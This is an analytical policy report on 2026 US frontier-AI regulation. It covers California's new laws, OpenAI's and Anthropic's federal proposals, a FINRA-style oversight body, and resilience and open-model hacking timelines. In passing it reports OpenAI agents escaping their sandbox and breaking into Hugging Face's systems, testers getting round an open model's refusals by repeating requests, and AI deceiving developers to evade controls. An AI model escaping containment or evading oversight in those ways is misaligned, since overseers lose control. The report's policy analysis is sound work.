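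AB 1405 bars auditors from taking on a client if a financial or business interest would impair their independence, and from seeking a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier version would have barred them from working for the company for 12 months afterward, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Without that rule, an auditor can still hope for a job offer after the audit. The registry may also open a year after Illinois's first mandatory audits. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told CIO Dive that the two laws were a first step toward a system with more required audits.

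OpenAI had more at stake in SB 1119, which lawmakers named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025. His parents are suing OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). The law requires companies to have crisis protocols and parental controls, and to tell parents if a child turns off safety settings. Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* calls it the first state law to require independent child safety audits and warns of significant civil liability for violations. OpenAI announced its support on August 31, before the September post. SB 1119 is the only one of the four that directly regulates a product like ChatGPT, and it concerns youth protection, which OpenAI's blueprint would leave to the states.

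The federal approach to DNA screening relied on conditions attached to research funding. AB 1864 addresses this weakness by covering suppliers that make synthetic DNA in California or sell it to anyone there, whoever funds the buyer's work. Suppliers must publicly attest that they follow the federal screening framework as revised in September 2024. Those that don't can face fines of up to $5,000 a day, according to CalMatters' *AB 1864* (2026). The cost falls on biotechnology companies, not OpenAI.

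None of the four laws limits the training or release of frontier models. OpenAI would have preferred Congress to require independent assessments, but it accepted California's version to build momentum for federal action.

### Lehane's November essay

On November 4, the day after Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress, Lehane published an essay titled "2028: The AI Election". According to Jolyen's *OpenAI Executive Proposes AI Policy Agenda Ahead of 2028 U.S. Election*, he compared AI's economic disruption with the conditions behind the New Deal and proposed policies on safety, taxation, child protection, affordability and competition with China. DCNews' *Nota secretă OpenAI către pretendenții la președinția SUA*, a Romanian account of Politico's reporting, says he had already sent a private memo to about six possible presidential candidates. He warned them in it that opposing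 data centers could become the 2028 equivalent of the 2002 vote for the Iraq war if the United States lost its lead to China.

The essay's main addition on safety was a mechanism to restrict or shut down dangerous AI systems. Key4biz's *Vittoria dei Democratici e rivolta contro i data center, OpenAI cambia registro*, an Italian report, says Lehane reserved it for the most extreme cases. If the government held this power, it would go beyond the June blueprint, in which CAISI could only make recommendations. The mechanism also resembles a requirement in SB 1047, which OpenAI opposed in 2024. Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, questioned OpenAI's support for stronger standards because of that record. But Lehane offered the idea as an agenda for candidates in an election two years away, so OpenAI was still asking Congress for a law that would let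 developers decide whether to release their models.

The essay also shows why supporting safeguards could help OpenAI politically. In polling that Lehane cited, 53 percent of voters wanted AI development to continue with stronger safeguards and oversight, while 24 percent wanted a pause, according to Qazinform's *The AI debate is about to change*. OpenAI's position is close to the larger group's. The June blueprint and the September endorsements came before the election, so it cannot explain them. But a Democratic Congress is less likely to override state laws unless companies accept substantial federal duties in return.

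## Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework

Anthropic published a plan for a federal law on June 10, 2026, eight days after OpenAI published its own. Anthropic's plan would give the government ways to stop a dangerous model, a power that OpenAI would deny to CAISI, and would preempt less state law than OpenAI's. A year earlier, Anthropic had asked for little more than disclosure.

### From disclosure to binding rules

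Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) appeared six days after the Senate removed the freeze on state AI laws, and it detailed the federal transparency standard that Amodei had called for in his op-ed. Under the proposal, the largest developers would publish a "Secure Development Framework" explaining how they assess and reduce the risk that a model will help make weapons of mass destruction or cause harm by acting on its own. They would also publish a system card, which summarizes a model's tests and safeguards, and certify that they were following their frameworks. Lying about compliance would be illegal. Anthropic mentioned one possible threshold for coverage, annual revenue of about $100 million, which is a fifth of the figure that the state frontier laws use.

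No outsider would have checked these documents, and a developer that honestly described a dangerous model could still have released it. Anthropic argued that rigid government standards would be counterproductive because evaluation methods go out of date within months. In December 2025 Anthropic was still asking Congress for a transparency law to make the rules consistent across the country.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the change of position in an essay released with the framework. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, nobody knew what form the risks of AI would take, so detailed laws would probably have missed the important ones. Citing Anthropic's experience with its own voluntary safety policy, he warned that when a company sets requirements in advance, those that turn out to matter little can take up 95 percent of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks are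 left out. Transparency was meant to produce evidence for better-targeted laws later.

He thought Mythos supplied that evidence and that it was time for "more serious and binding regulation". He compared AI to cars, airplanes and drugs, and wanted rules modeled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with outside testing and government power to block or reverse a release.

Mythos is strong evidence for Amodei's warning about hacking, but his other two warnings, about biological weapons and AI systems that act outside human control, were still predictions. The following month, OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox, which bore out the warning about control. His earlier worry about bad tests still applies, since the framework itself describes the discipline of evaluating frontier AI as "young". Anthropic therefore proposes keeping specific tests out of the statute and letting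 developers and outside evaluators choose them.

### Which companies and risks it covers

Anthropic (2026) divides the framework into duties for developers and public spending on resilience. The duties apply to companies that train models with more than 10^25 calculations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The compute threshold is a tenth of the one in the state laws and matches the European Union's.

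The financial tests also differ from the states'. California, New York and Illinois count a company's total revenue, so a big retailer that trained one very large model would qualify. Anthropic counts only revenue from AI, but its spending test would cover a well-funded lab that had not yet sold anything. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* estimates that the rules would cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta. A government agency that Anthropic does not name would review the criteria at least once a year. Anthropic expects that Congress may eventually need a threshold based on what models can do, because dangerous models may become cheaper to train.

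Developers would have to test for four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research and development that could make the other three worse. The list leaves out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, which appeared in both the 2025 proposal and the state laws.

### Reports and outside evaluators

Each developer would publish a safety framework, follow it, name the executive responsible for it and certify its compliance every year. It would also publish a system card when releasing a model that was materially more capable than its earlier models or had materially weaker safeguards.

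The framework's main addition to state law is a public risk report at least every six months. The report would cover all the models a developer offers to customers, plus any substantially riskier ones it uses internally, and would estimate the risk that remains after safeguards. Developers could redact trade secrets and information whose release would endanger security, but a reader of the public version should still be able to reach a conclusion similar to that of someone who had seen everything the company knows.

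Within six months of the law's enactment, developers would also have to start working regularly with at least one independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted reports, have access to the company's most capable models and be able to question its staff. It would then publish a review of whether the redactions were justified and whether it disagreed with the company's risk estimate. Unlike Illinois's auditors, these evaluators would give their own opinion of how dangerous the models are.

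Companies might choose the most lenient evaluator, so Anthropic suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, particularly in high-stakes cases. It also suggests that a common industry fund could pay the evaluators. It concedes that a mature group of evaluators does not yet exist, which makes the six-month deadline ambitious. A government agency could eventually take over the evaluations.

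Developers would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, as in California, compared with 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Anthropic's definition of an incident is broader in one respect, because the theft of a model's weights would count even if nobody was hurt. Loss of control would still count only if it caused death or injury. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they attacked Hugging Face, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack only if the agents had also deceived the company to get around its controls or caused enough damage to count as catastrophic.

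### Options for stopping a model

Developers would face fines for skipping evaluations or failing to report incidents, whichever form of enforcement Congress chose. The fines would rise with repeated violations and with global revenue, but Anthropic did not propose a percentage. For a company with $500 million in revenue, a 1 percent fine would be $5 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million for a first violation under the state laws, and the gap would widen as revenue grew.

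Anthropic was less definite about blocking a model's release. It wrote that there should "ultimately" be a way to block or deter dangerous releases, but it offered lawmakers options they could combine. They could also start with a lighter version and revisit it as models and evaluators improved.

In its main option, an agency would review the published documents and look for four violations:

- The developer did not complete and publish a required system card, risk report or evaluation.
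- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access to do the work properly.
- The developer's assessment or the outside evaluation found that its models, as deployed, posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite their safeguards.

The agency could then seek a fine or a ban on deploying further covered models until the developer corrected the violation. In extreme cases, it could seek limits on models already in use.

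Anthropic pairs these powers with possible safeguards against overreach. Congress could require the agency to go to court for each remedy. If a catastrophe were imminent, the agency might act first, but its order would be reversed after a set period unless a court upheld it. The agency could act only on the four violations, not on its own judgment of the risk. It would have to hold equally capable models to the same standard, and developers could get fast court review.

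The Commerce Department suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two days after Anthropic published these ideas. Under the proposed safeguards, an agency would have needed to identify one of the four violations before suspending the models, and a judge could have examined the evidence. But the same limits could slow the response to a real danger. If a customer discovered after a release that a model gave useful instructions for making a virus, the agency could not act until the developer or an evaluator recorded the risk as significant, and the next risk report might be months away.

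The plan is also looser than Amodei's comparison with aircraft suggests. An aircraft maker needs federal certification before a new design can carry passengers. Under the framework, nobody outside the company would have to examine a new model before its release. The developer would publish the system card when it released the model, and the evaluator would review the six-monthly risk report. The power to block releases would mostly apply to models a developer wanted to release after a violation.

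### The condition for preemption

Anthropic opposes preemption unless Congress first passes a law on catastrophic risks at least as strict as "the strongest measures" in the framework. *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (Rozen, 2026) contrasts this position with Trump's call for a law that would supersede state rules. Anthropic's position has also changed, since the transparency law it wanted in December would no longer be enough.

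The standard for preemption is hard to apply. If the strongest measure is the power to stop a model, a federal law without that power would not justify preemption. But Anthropic presents the power as a set of options and allows lighter measures at first, so a member of Congress could leave it out and still claim to have followed the framework. The word "strongest" favors the stricter reading, under which the law must include the power.

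Under the framework, even a strong enough federal law could override state rules only on functions that Congress expressly took over, such as testing for catastrophic risk, licensing evaluators or closely related reporting. Courts could not infer that Congress meant to take over the rest of AI regulation. Anthropic names child safety and consumer protection among the subjects that would stay with the states.

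Courts would also have to resolve any ambiguity in favor of the states. Judges have applied their own presumption against preemption inconsistently, so a written rule would make outcomes easier to predict. Complying with the federal law would not give a developer immunity, a safe harbor or a presumption against liability in state lawsuits. Anthropic goes further here than OpenAI, which opposed only "blanket" safe harbors.

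Suppose Congress passed a law that only required large developers to publish a safety framework and a short description of each model, and that overrode every state law on frontier AI safety. Anthropic would oppose the override because the law would not provide for evaluators, incident reports or a way to stop a model. It could accept the disclosure duty as a federal minimum, with SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws still in force.

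If Congress insisted on some preemption, Anthropic's other conditions would preserve some state protections. California's requirement to publish a safety framework might be preempted, but Illinois would keep its audits and New York would keep its 72-hour deadline, because Congress would not have taken over those functions. Someone injured with a model's help could still sue, and the developer could not defeat the claim just by showing that it had published the right documents. OpenAI's wording would probably displace all of these state duties, because they address the same frontier risks as the federal law.

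A federal law that met Anthropic's condition could still weaken one state protection. If Congress adopted the framework's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents and preempted state reporting rules, New York and Illinois would lose their 72-hour deadlines. Congress could prevent this by adopting the 72-hour deadline or by letting states set shorter deadlines than the federal one.

### Too much power, or too little

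Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) said the ideas went "far beyond" anything Washington was seriously considering, and predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. Several arguments against government approval of models were already circulating.

In May, the Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) pointed out that the FAA takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft, while developers often develop an AI model in months. This is a good reason not to copy the FAA, but it has less force against a framework that lets developers release models without prior approval. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* doubted that officials could certify any model as safe when its own developers cannot predict all its failures. Evaluators under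 Anthropic's framework would only have to judge how much risk remained, not certify safety. Still, if they missed a danger, the agency would have no grounds to act.

Political abuse is a more serious worry. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) warned that a power to vet models would invite regulatory capture and retaliation against companies the government dislikes. Anthropic's safeguards partly address this objection by limiting the agency to a list of violations. But the agency would also judge whether an evaluator was qualified and independent enough. A hostile administration could therefore disqualify a developer's evaluator, perhaps over links to effective altruism, and then delay the developer's next model. A court could correct that, but perhaps not before a competitor had launched.

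Londoño nonetheless preferred a formal regime set up by Congress to the improvised controls on Fable 5, because it would require public reasons and a chance to appeal. Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, in Out of Control's *What's Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?*, also wanted a statute with clear standards under civilian control. They expected Anthropic to use the dispute to promote a licensing regime, which they oppose. These critics accept the need for legal limits on officials but not the blocking power in Anthropic's framework.

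In *AI #173*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) called the proposals good ideas but "far from sufficient". He wanted a general category for unforeseen dangers and fines large enough to matter. He also noted that Anthropic never defines the "imminent" risk that would let an agency act before going to court. Officials had just shut off Fable 5 with 90 minutes' notice, and he saw no imminent danger in that case.

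Mowshowitz also objected that Anthropic had ignored models that companies use only internally. He overstated this, since the risk reports must consider internal use, but Anthropic does not make clear whether the agency could stop a company from running a dangerous model internally. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, in comments reproduced by the advocacy group Encode, warned that barriers to release could make this problem worse, because companies would keep advanced models to themselves for longer while outside experts had no access. Anthropic's evaluators would reduce that risk if they could examine unreleased models, but the framework gives them access only to a developer's "most capable models" and does not specify whether these include unreleased ones.

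Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction, thought Amodei's essay played down the danger and complained that loss of control got "one throwaway line". The framework discusses loss of control at more length, but its resilience section offers only "promising directions" on it, such as building ways to detect and shut down AI systems that escape their developers' control.

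### Hassabis's standards body

On July 14, two weeks after the restrictions on Fable 5 ended, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis proposed a different regulator in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that oversees American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The AI industry would provide most of its funding. Independent experts would hold a majority on its board, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

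The body would identify frontier models by their scores on a set of benchmarks, which it would update as AI improved. This avoids the weakness of a compute threshold, which can miss small but dangerous models. But a developer would not know for certain whether it was covered until it had run the tests, and it might train a model to score just below the cutoff.

Developers would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Tests would cover cyberattacks, biological threats and signs that a model was deceiving people or trying to get around its safeguards. Once the testing had proved "effective and robust", frontier models, including foreign models and those with published weights, would have to pass it before release in the United States. Hassabis wanted the body to eventually develop its own secret tests, so that companies could not train their models to pass them. The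 body could also coordinate a slowdown among the labs if the risks became serious enough.

Under Anthropic's framework, evaluators would give an opinion, an agency would decide whether to act on it, and under the strictest safeguard a judge would make the final decision. Hassabis would have one organization write the tests, run them and, in the mandatory phase, decide which models pass. That organization would examine a dangerous model before its public release, which might not happen under Anthropic's framework. His version would also concentrate more power in a body that the companies fund, and he said nothing about appeals.

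Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis roughly agreed on outside testing and on a body able to limit access to dangerous systems. This overstated Altman's agreement, since OpenAI's blueprint did not give CAISI the power to limit access.

The FINRA model quickly gained support. According to *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026), Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella endorsed it, Elon Musk called it a good starting point, and even David Sacks preferred it to direct government regulation. Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, developed with help from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, that would put the new body under the SEC.

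FINRA's own record is mixed. Kahn cites the consulting firm SLCG, which examined FINRA's power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted". FINRA labeled none in the first year, although SLCG thought at least 13 should have qualified. A former FINRA enforcement chief has said that some large firms find it cheaper to pay its fines than to comply. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio wanted a "clear and precise roadmap" from voluntary to mandatory testing, but Hassabis did not provide one. Hassabis set no date and did not say who would decide whether the tests were effective, so companies that sat on the board could have a say in when their own obligations began.

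Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compared industry funding to the credit-rating system before the 2008 financial crisis, in which bond issuers paid the agencies that rated them. They proposed that only money from outside the industry should pay for writing the safety standards. AI companies could fund shared testing tools, and would sign multiyear agreements guaranteeing evaluators access to their models, including unreleased ones. These agreements would close the gap over internal models in both proposals, but only if companies agreed to them or Congress required them.

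Hassabis did not mention state laws in his essay, though Google had asked for preemption in 2025. Without an act of Congress, a developer whose model passed the new body's tests would still have to publish a safety framework in California and, from 2028, pay for an audit in Illinois.

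## Resilience as a policy programme

In their June 2026 plans, Anthropic and OpenAI proposed duties on developers and also asked for public action on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm done with AI. A rule on developers might require a company to train its model to refuse to help attack a hospital. A resilience measure would pay to fix security flaws in the hospital's computers, which would also protect it from attackers using another company's model or no model at all.

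### Adaptation and the case against restriction

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) traces AI harm through five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, one of them uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. Rules on developers act on the first two steps, while what the paper calls adaptation acts on the last three.

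Suppose a criminal uses a model to write fake emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer, hoping to steal files and sell them to a foreign government. The manufacturer could make staff contact details harder to find, teach staff to recognize such emails, and limit who can open sensitive files. It could also plant misleading documents on its servers, so that a successful theft would be worth less. Resilience, in this account, is a society's capacity to keep making such adjustments as AI changes.

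Bernardi and colleagues wanted adaptation to complement rules on developers. They expected those rules to become less effective as training got cheaper. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took at least $4.6 million of computing, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed it could match that performance for a tenth of the cost. A rule set at a fixed level of capability would therefore cover more and more small developers. The state frontier laws avoid this by covering only the largest training runs, but they have little effect on a smaller developer that reaches the same capability later.

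Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more combative case for resilience in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They expect AI to spread through the economy gradually, as electricity did, and want governments to put resilience at the center of their strategy. They reject "nonproliferation", their word for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licenses, export controls and bans on publishing model weights. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, they argue, so enforcing such limits would take increasingly harsh measures. They say the limits would also concentrate the market, and a flaw in one dominant model would expose every product built on it.

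"AI as Normal Technology" recommends, among other steps, protecting institutions such as the free press, increasing technical expertise in government, and building early warning systems. It argues that these steps would help however AI develops. It also favors competition and open models, but concedes that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

Narayanan and Kapoor's list of resilience measures includes transparency requirements for developers, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Much of California's SB 53 would therefore count as resilience. They mainly object to government control over who may build or release a model.

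### What OpenAI and Anthropic want governments to build

OpenAI's November 2025 post *AI progress and recommendations* called for an "AI resilience ecosystem" like the field of cybersecurity, where security software, encryption, common standards, monitoring and emergency response teams, rather than any single policy or company, made the internet safe enough for banking and shopping. OpenAI saw "a powerful role" for governments in promoting something similar through industrial policy, but proposed no program or budget. The same post also argued that most developers working at roughly the capability level of the time should face minimal new regulatory burdens and no "50-state patchwork".

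The third chapter of OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint was more specific, calling for stronger export controls on chips and for investment in computing and energy so that the government could test and run frontier models when national security required it. Its proposed ban on unevaluated models in government would apply to whole systems, including their safeguards, and in sensitive settings would also stop agencies from buying products that relied on such models. The chapter also called for AI-enabled defenses against biological and cyber attacks that would work "regardless of where threats originate", and for legal certainty that developers may share safety information.

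Export controls fit awkwardly in a chapter on resilience, because they limit who gets powerful AI instead of helping people withstand its misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor list them under nonproliferation. Export controls would also hold back OpenAI's Chinese competitors.

Anthropic went into much more detail in the second part of its framework. Its biological measures start with screening DNA orders and vetting people who handle the most dangerous pathogens. Anthropic also wants disease surveillance that can detect an unfamiliar pathogen, reusable respirators for essential workers, buildings that slow airborne infection, and factories that can switch quickly to making a new vaccine. A pathogen can spread and evolve after release without further action by the attacker, so early detection matters more than it does for most weapons.

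On cybersecurity, Anthropic proposes funding repairs to the open-source and aging software that critical infrastructure relies on, and sending engineers to water utilities, school districts and regional hospitals that cannot afford their own. It wants the government's cybersecurity agency to handle 10 to 100 times as many reported software flaws as it does now, each in less than seven days. It also wants a reserve of equipment that takes a long time to replace, such as the relays that protect power grids.

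Neither company published a cost estimate or a schedule with these requests. Anthropic wrote that the most important investments "take years to build and cannot be stood up in a crisis". The other times in this table are rough estimates based on what each measure involves.

| Measure | Proposed by | Who acts | Who pays | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tighter chip export controls | OpenAI | Commerce Department | Chip makers, through lost sales | Months |
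| More computing and energy capacity | OpenAI | Congress, agencies and private builders | Taxpayers and investors | Years |
| Ban on unevaluated models in government | OpenAI | Federal agencies | Agencies and their suppliers | Months, once recognized tests exist |
| Screening of DNA orders | Anthropic | Congress and DNA suppliers | Suppliers and their customers | Months after a law passes |
| Disease surveillance, respirators and vaccine capacity | Anthropic | Health agencies | Taxpayers | Years |
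| Faster handling of software flaws | Anthropic | Federal cybersecurity agency | Taxpayers | Months to years |
| Binding schedules for installing security updates | Anthropic | Regulators and infrastructure operators | Operators, with public money for tools | Months, longer for industrial equipment |
| Replacing obsolete equipment | Anthropic | Operators and federal agencies | Mostly taxpayers | Years |

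Several of these measures are regulations. DNA suppliers would have to screen their customers, utilities would have to install updates on a fixed schedule, and makers of software used in critical infrastructure would have to announce when they will stop supporting it. These duties would fall mostly on companies that do not develop frontier AI.

In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba announced that the OpenAI Foundation, the company's affiliated nonprofit, would make AI resilience its next major program. The foundation can pay for research and pilot projects, but it cannot order a utility to update its software.

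### Unemployment insurance and other help for displaced workers

Both companies also want governments to prepare for job losses. OpenAI published a paper on industrial policy in April 2026 and summarized it in *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*. The company proposed first making sure that existing programs such as unemployment insurance and food assistance can cope with a surge in claims. Extra cash, training and wage insurance would then start automatically once disruption passed set thresholds. OpenAI also proposed benefits that follow workers from job to job, a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a share in AI-driven growth, and a shift in taxes toward capital.

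OpenAI called these ideas "early and exploratory" and offered research grants of up to $100,000 for work on them. Axios' *OpenAI proposes new AI doom scenario* (2026) judged many of them politically implausible unless AI caused enough disruption to reshape American political coalitions. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a New Deal* (2026) reported that critics considered the paper a cover for "regulatory nihilism".

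Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework*, published the same day as its safety framework, is more concrete. Anthropic (2026) matches its proposals to the unemployment rate.

| Unemployment | Main measures | Who acts | Who pays | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 5 percent | Investment accounts for all, wage insurance, training grants, tax credits for firms that redeploy staff | Congress | Federal government; AI company shares could help fund accounts | Start now, because accounts grow slowly |
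| About 10 percent | Longer unemployment benefits, payments to people who have used them up | Congress and states | Payroll taxes and federal funds | Fast only if states have modernized their systems |
| Above historical peaks | Long-term income support, possibly a universal basic income | Congress | New taxes, perhaps on capital gains, consumption or AI use | Undecided |

Wage insurance tops up the pay of people who lose a job and take a worse-paid one. According to Anthropic, American evidence suggests that it can pay for itself through lower unemployment benefits and higher tax receipts, but studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging. The company also says the evidence on traditional government retraining is mixed, and that short programs tied to particular employers have done better.

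Reforming unemployment insurance is the most practical of these proposals because the insurance already exists. A 1970 program extends benefits when a state's unemployment is high, but it can respond late and unevenly, so Congress has repeatedly passed emergency extensions. Anthropic wants a uniform automatic trigger for extending benefits, and new computer systems to deliver the money. During the pandemic, many states' old systems took months to apply the emergency extensions and made billions of dollars in improper payments.

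The National Employment Law Project's *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't* (2026) drew the same lesson from the pandemic and warned against waiting for the next crisis. Senator Ron Wyden and six colleagues had already drafted a Senate bill that Congress could start from, the *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act* (2025).

Better computers would not fix the rules on who qualifies for unemployment insurance. Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* explains that states fund benefits mainly through payroll taxes and claimants must have earned enough, generally over 12 months. A graduate who cannot find a first job therefore gets no benefits. Yet Anthropic cites early evidence of weaker employment growth among entry-level workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. Anthropic's proposed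 payments to new workers who cannot find a job belong to the 10 percent tier, so young people could struggle for years before the payments began.

Overall unemployment is far below that level. Fortune (2026) reported that it was 4.2 percent in June, and that Anthropic's economist Peter McCrory had so far seen no significant effect of AI on the American labor market. Weeks earlier, Dario Amodei had argued that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". McCrory's finding weakens the case for new taxes now, but not the case for replacing state computer systems, which would take years and would help in any recession.

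Anthropic wrote that it was "ready and willing to pay our fair share", and listed a levy on AI use as one possible source of revenue without endorsing it. Gizmodo's *What Happens If AI Causes 25% Unemployment?* put Anthropic's pledge at $350 million. The Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* argued that AI companies should pay into the system, and objected that OpenAI's proposed aid for particular industries resembled Trade Adjustment Assistance, a defunct program whose strict eligibility rules excluded many workers. A trigger based on the overall unemployment rate avoids that problem because nobody has to prove that AI took a particular job.

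One of Anthropic's proposals would bind employers. If unemployment reached about 10 percent, Anthropic would support regulations on how fast firms replace workers with AI, provided they applied to every firm. Amodei's September call for a slower pace was about safety, but his company had already accepted an economic reason to slow the use of AI.

### Using the months before open models catch up

Security measures do the most good before attackers get a new capability. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". Researchers can now estimate the length of this buffer for hacking.

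In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen, in two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed like closed models released four to seven months before it, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months, using a newer model, GLM-5.3.

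Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous new hacking skill in April, as Mythos did. If open models lag by four to seven months, anyone could download one with the same skill between August and November. If they lag by ten months, that would happen the following February. AISI cautions that its figures cannot be used to predict whether or when open models will match the April jump, so defenders should plan for the shorter estimates.

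The fastest gains come from software that one company can fix for everyone. In April and May, a browser maker with early access could use the closed model to find flaws and then send the fixes to its users automatically. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives vetted companies this head start. But a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each, using fixes that developers had published but not yet shipped to users. The buffer for any one flaw can therefore end as soon as its fix becomes public, even if open models are months behind in finding new flaws. This supports Anthropic's request for much faster handling of flaws and updates.

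A hospital has more to do. Over the summer, it could list its machines, install overdue updates, disconnect equipment that does not need the internet and adopt phishing-resistant logins. Many small hospitals lack the staff for this, so the visiting engineers that Anthropic proposes would help, but only if the government had hired them before April. Congress is unlikely to create and staff such a program in four months.

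By autumn the hospital would still have devices that their makers no longer update, and replacing them could take years. Meanwhile, it could isolate them behind equipment that lets data flow in only one direction. A public reserve of spare parts would help a power or water company recover faster after a successful attack.

Once open models catch up, their built-in safeguards offer little protection. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by repeating the requests a few times. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it.

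Preparation should still help. GLM-5.2 stalled after about step 11 of AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. The simulation also had no active defenders, so a real network that people were monitoring would be harder to break into. Hospitals that had done the basic preparation would probably fare better than those that had not.

This assumes that the developer keeps control of its model. If thieves copied the weights in April, or the developer published them, defenders would get no buffer. Resilience therefore depends partly on rules about protecting weights and testing models early. In their May 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that voluntary testing before release, done well, could give defenders more time.

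### Can resilience replace regulation?

The best argument for resilience is that it helps whatever the source of the threat. A federal law on frontier developers can't make a Chinese company withdraw an open-weight model, but fixing weaknesses in a water system makes it safer from every attacker. Better disease surveillance would also help in a natural pandemic. Resilience doesn't require predicting which model will prove dangerous, or denying researchers a useful tool because a few people might misuse it.

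Kapoor and Narayanan add a historical argument. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find software flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders adopted these tools too, and had better access to their own systems than attackers did. By contrast, the US government tried to restrict encryption software but backed down, and encryption became the basis of online banking. They expect restrictions on AI to provide a delay of at most a few months, which fits the recent evidence on hacking.

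They count it as an advantage that resilience "does not impose costs on AI companies". The measures the companies list would still have to be paid for, mostly by taxpayers, utilities, hospitals and DNA suppliers. A developer that earns money from a model while others pay to defend against it has less reason to make the model safer. Congress could change that with a levy on AI companies or liability for the harm their models cause. Neither company's resilience chapter proposes a levy, and Anthropic discusses one only in connection with job losses.

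Time is the greater difficulty, because open models may catch up in months, while Anthropic itself says the most important defenses take years. The obvious answer is to start now, but Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the federal government is bad at this kind of work, which needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies. They note that the government has not acted even on transparency and audits, which both sides of the argument support. If Congress never funds a resilience strategy, the public would be left with neither defenses nor rules.

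Resilience also works better against some dangers than others, because a hospital can restore its files from a backup but no one can recall a contagious pathogen. Anthropic itself has only early ideas for resilience against AI that escapes its developers' control. Ordinary security would help somewhat, since OpenAI's escaped agents had to break into Hugging Face's systems in July much as human hackers would, but it might not be enough against a far more capable system. Narayanan and Kapoor can recommend open models partly because they doubt that AI will become uncontrollable. Someone who thinks that outcome is likely has good reason to restrict who can build the most powerful systems, even if doing so concentrates the market.

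In 2026 neither company asked Congress to choose resilience over regulation. Anthropic calls its biological measures "the societal complement" to the duties on developers. OpenAI wrote that strong institutions were necessary but that no evaluation process could eliminate every risk, a clear change from its November 2025 post. Congress could still pass the companies' preferred federal rule and postpone funding for resilience measures, including those for hospitals. Duties on developers and preemption of state law can fit in one statute, whereas most resilience measures need money every year, often through state-run programs.

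## The House bills, from a three-year freeze to a federal floor

Two House members had already tried to combine preemption with duties on developers in a single statute. On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft, which sponsors circulate for comment before introducing a bill. In July they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, and in November Trahan outlined a third version. The July bill kept most of the draft's duties on developers, but the preemption changed with each version.

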